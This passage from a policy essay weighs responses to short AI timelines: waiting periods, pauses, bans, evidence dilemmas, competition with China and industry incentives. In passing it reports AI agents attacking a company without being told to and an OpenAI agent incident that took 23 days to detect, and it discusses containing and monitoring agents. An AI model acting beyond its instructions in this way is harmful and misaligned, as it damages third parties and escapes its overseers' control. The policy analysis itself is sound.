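Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much time such measures would gain. The table adds a calculation of how each delay would change the 60 per cent figure in the earlier illustration, where the median is 12 months away and the response takes 16 months.

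| Measure | Estimated delay | Chance the milestone comes first |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60% |
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days | 60% |
| 14-day wait after each new model | 2 weeks | 59% |
| 60-to-90-day wait after each improvement | 2 months | 55% |
| Amodei's extra year | 12 months | 21% |

The delays in the third and fourth rows are for a Superhuman AI Researcher. For AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, Lifland's estimates are about four weeks and 3.5 to 5 months. All these estimates are medians of wide ranges, and they come from modelling by a group whose main model had just failed to predict METR's result. But the modelling would have to be wrong by a factor of six for the 60-to-90-day wait to provide even one extra year.

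The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. In September he compared Amodei's plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when one ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says he should have written 85 instead of 50. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the dangerous point. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by 84 days, or less if staff kept making progress with the previous model during the waits.

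### Calls for a pause or a ban

The AI Futures Project wants companies to stop research that improves AI as soon as possible. The United States would then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. It would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so slowing down at home would not be enough. Lifland and colleagues add that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher. Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

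Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, joined the warnings in November. "How humanity acts over the next year will have great consequence," he wrote, in a post reproduced in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, and asked the industry to leave its "default path". He didn't say how, and Common Dreams reports that Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, told readers to notice the omission. Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that government should make it do so. Fithian suggests immediately stopping the training of new frontier models and negotiating with China.

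Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, goes further, arguing in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should not wait for another warning shot. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would ban superintelligent systems and pause advanced development until federal safety rules exist.

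That bill's ban and its temporary pause depend on timelines in different ways. If superintelligence would be too dangerous whenever it arrived, a ban on it is justified whether it is one year away or thirty, and the forecast affects only how soon legislators need to pass the ban. A well-drafted ban would also have few downsides while nobody could build superintelligence. The temporary pause would stop work on systems that people want to use now, so it is much harder to justify if the danger is decades away.

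### Acting on weak evidence

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, objects mainly to the evidence. He puts the chance that AI will end the world by 2030 at zero. When Hinton suggested a risk of 10 per cent or more, Huang replied, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Hinton answered that nobody can calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed, and that even a small chance of extinction deserves serious attention because no one could undo it.

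Neither number came from a test, and Huang's covers only the end of the world, not the botnet Amodei warned about. A government could agree with Huang about extinction and still want to prevent hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Huang thinks existing law can deal with AI and that new rules should wait until a clear gap appears, as Whiteside reports in *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation*. Waiting is sensible if the first serious failures are small enough to recover from, as those of 2026 were. It works badly if damage grows quickly after the gap appears, because legislators would only then start a process that usually takes years.

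The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early on thin evidence, they may adopt measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be too late to prevent harm.

Part of the dilemma is avoidable because AI companies already have some of the missing evidence. METR's assessment was more persuasive because its staff saw data that the public couldn't. Governments could justify requiring companies to show such data to outside evaluators without assuming much about timelines, and their next decision would be better informed whatever the data showed.

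### The cost of a false alarm

If the 15 per cent in the illustration is right, there is about an 85 per cent chance that the milestone will not arrive within 16 months. Most such warnings would therefore look like false alarms afterwards, even though the people who gave them had judged the odds correctly. A public that sees several in a row may stop listening. Every warning carries that risk, which is a good reason to state the probability along with the date.

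In 2023, researchers and executives signed a letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The ethicists Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell were among those who objected that the letter ignored existing misuse in favour of hypothetical threats, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Companies went on to train far more powerful systems without a catastrophe. The letter could still have been right, since its signatories may have been worried about a small risk. But if Amodei is right that researchers had little to learn from the models of that time, the pause would have delayed useful products for little gain in safety.

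Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei, who hopes AI will cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI does bring such cures, a year's pause would mean a year of deaths that they would have prevented. Anyone who supports a pause because AI will soon be extraordinarily powerful has to take these deaths seriously, because the same power would produce the cures. A sceptic who expects neither the danger nor the cures soon should see less need for a pause, but should also expect it to lead to fewer deaths.

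Some critics think talk of superintelligence distracts from people who misuse the AI that already exists. Common Dreams reports that the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein told followers that no superintelligence is coming and that the risk is "technofascists". Systems that can monitor whole populations already exist, so recognizing this risk doesn't require a forecast. A law against such uses would be worth having on any timeline, but it would not stop AI agents from attacking a company without being told to.

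### Competition with China

President Trump's case against slowing down is mostly about China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he has called the companies' warnings a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A president who could act alone might well decide faster than Congress, but he would still have to learn of a problem before he could respond, and OpenAI took 23 days to discover that something was wrong with its own agents.

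Amodei shares part of Trump's concern. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that this objection applies to an American pause that China doesn't join. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. He also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes.

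The risk of being overtaken by China is a strong objection to a long pause by one country but a weak one to Amodei's waiting period, because a country can slow down by less than its lead without being overtaken. Waiting periods that delay a milestone by two months would use up little of the lead on most estimates, but the many years that Lifland thinks necessary would use up all of it.

Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model. If so, going faster would not keep China behind, and working on security might protect the American lead better than another month of progress.

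An agreement looks difficult but possible. China dismissed Amodei's September essay as coming from a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This is unsurprising because Amodei wants to negotiate with China while restricting its access to advanced chips. Still, the two governments have set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which they could build on.

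### Who gains from speed and who gains from alarm

Each side accuses the other of self-interest. Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Huang suspects the motives of AI leaders who spread "doomsday narratives". Hinton makes the same complaint about Nvidia, whose chips would go unsold in a slowdown. Share prices slipped on the Monday after Amodei's September essay because it raised the prospect of slower data-centre construction.

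Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote that essay, and the company went public in November. Claims that its AI is improving at an alarming rate may attract investors. In June, after Anthropic suggested a temporary slowdown, Gary Marcus called the idea an "incredible, cost-free piece of rhetoric" about an option the company didn't plan to take, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. A six-week delay and a 14-day wait do have a cost, so the criticism is less accurate now, although by Lifland's estimates they gain very little time.

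The suspicions are hard to reconcile. Trump finds it odd that companies would ask for rules that could bankrupt them. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, thinks the rules would protect the leading companies from newer rivals. Sacks also told the leading companies to slow down on their own if their unreleased models frightened them, and said they really fear having to pay for a damaging cyberattack. But if they fear that, they must think such an attack is possible, which is much of what Amodei claimed.

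Statements that go against a speaker's interests are more informative. Dina (2026) notes in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang said, only weeks before dismissing the danger, that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is not clearly on either side. He implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety concerns. Yet according to Wang, quoted in TheWrap, Zuckerberg has called on all laboratories to use the vast majority of their computing power for customers instead of recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project wants to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would have a similar effect. Zuckerberg's proposal would also suit a company that earns money by serving people, and without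 a way to check, rivals would have to take his word that Meta was complying.

### Plans for early and late arrival

Mowshowitz proposes that any plan should work if the crucial events come in 2027 and also if they come later. The EU's postponed duties for high-risk systems fail the first requirement, since the earliest of them now begin in December 2027. A pause with no condition for ending it fails the second. Mowshowitz also worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than one possibility.

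Some measures pass the test easily because they would be useful at any date. Huang thinks better containment and monitoring of AI agents could have prevented the incidents of 2026, as Hindustan Times reports in *Jensen Huang says AI cyber incidents should not be tolerated*. Amodei and Lifland want independent evaluators inside companies, compulsory risk assessments and public reports of serious incidents. The Medicare portal would have closed weeks earlier if OpenAI had reported the breach when it found it. The measures could still prove weak in practice. Mowshowitz thinks a company could satisfy a risk-assessment rule on paper, and he says evaluators have not received the full access companies promised.

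Waiting periods and pauses are worth much more if the milestone is close. They delay development now, and researchers learn more in the extra time if today's models resemble the dangerous ones. If the milestone is 24 years away, the models of 2026 may be as poor a guide to it as Amodei thinks those of 2023 were to the present, and his reason for rejecting a pause in 2023 would then apply again.

A government can also prepare a costly measure without using it yet. Amodei proposes a legal power to block the release, training or internal use of a model that presents an unacceptable risk to the public. Passing the law takes time whether timelines are short or long, but most of the economic cost comes only if officials use the power. Once it is in place, a response that might have taken 16 months could take weeks. Lifland expects bitter disputes about when to use it, because the science of assessing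 these risks is immature, but he would still rather have the government decide than let companies judge their own products.
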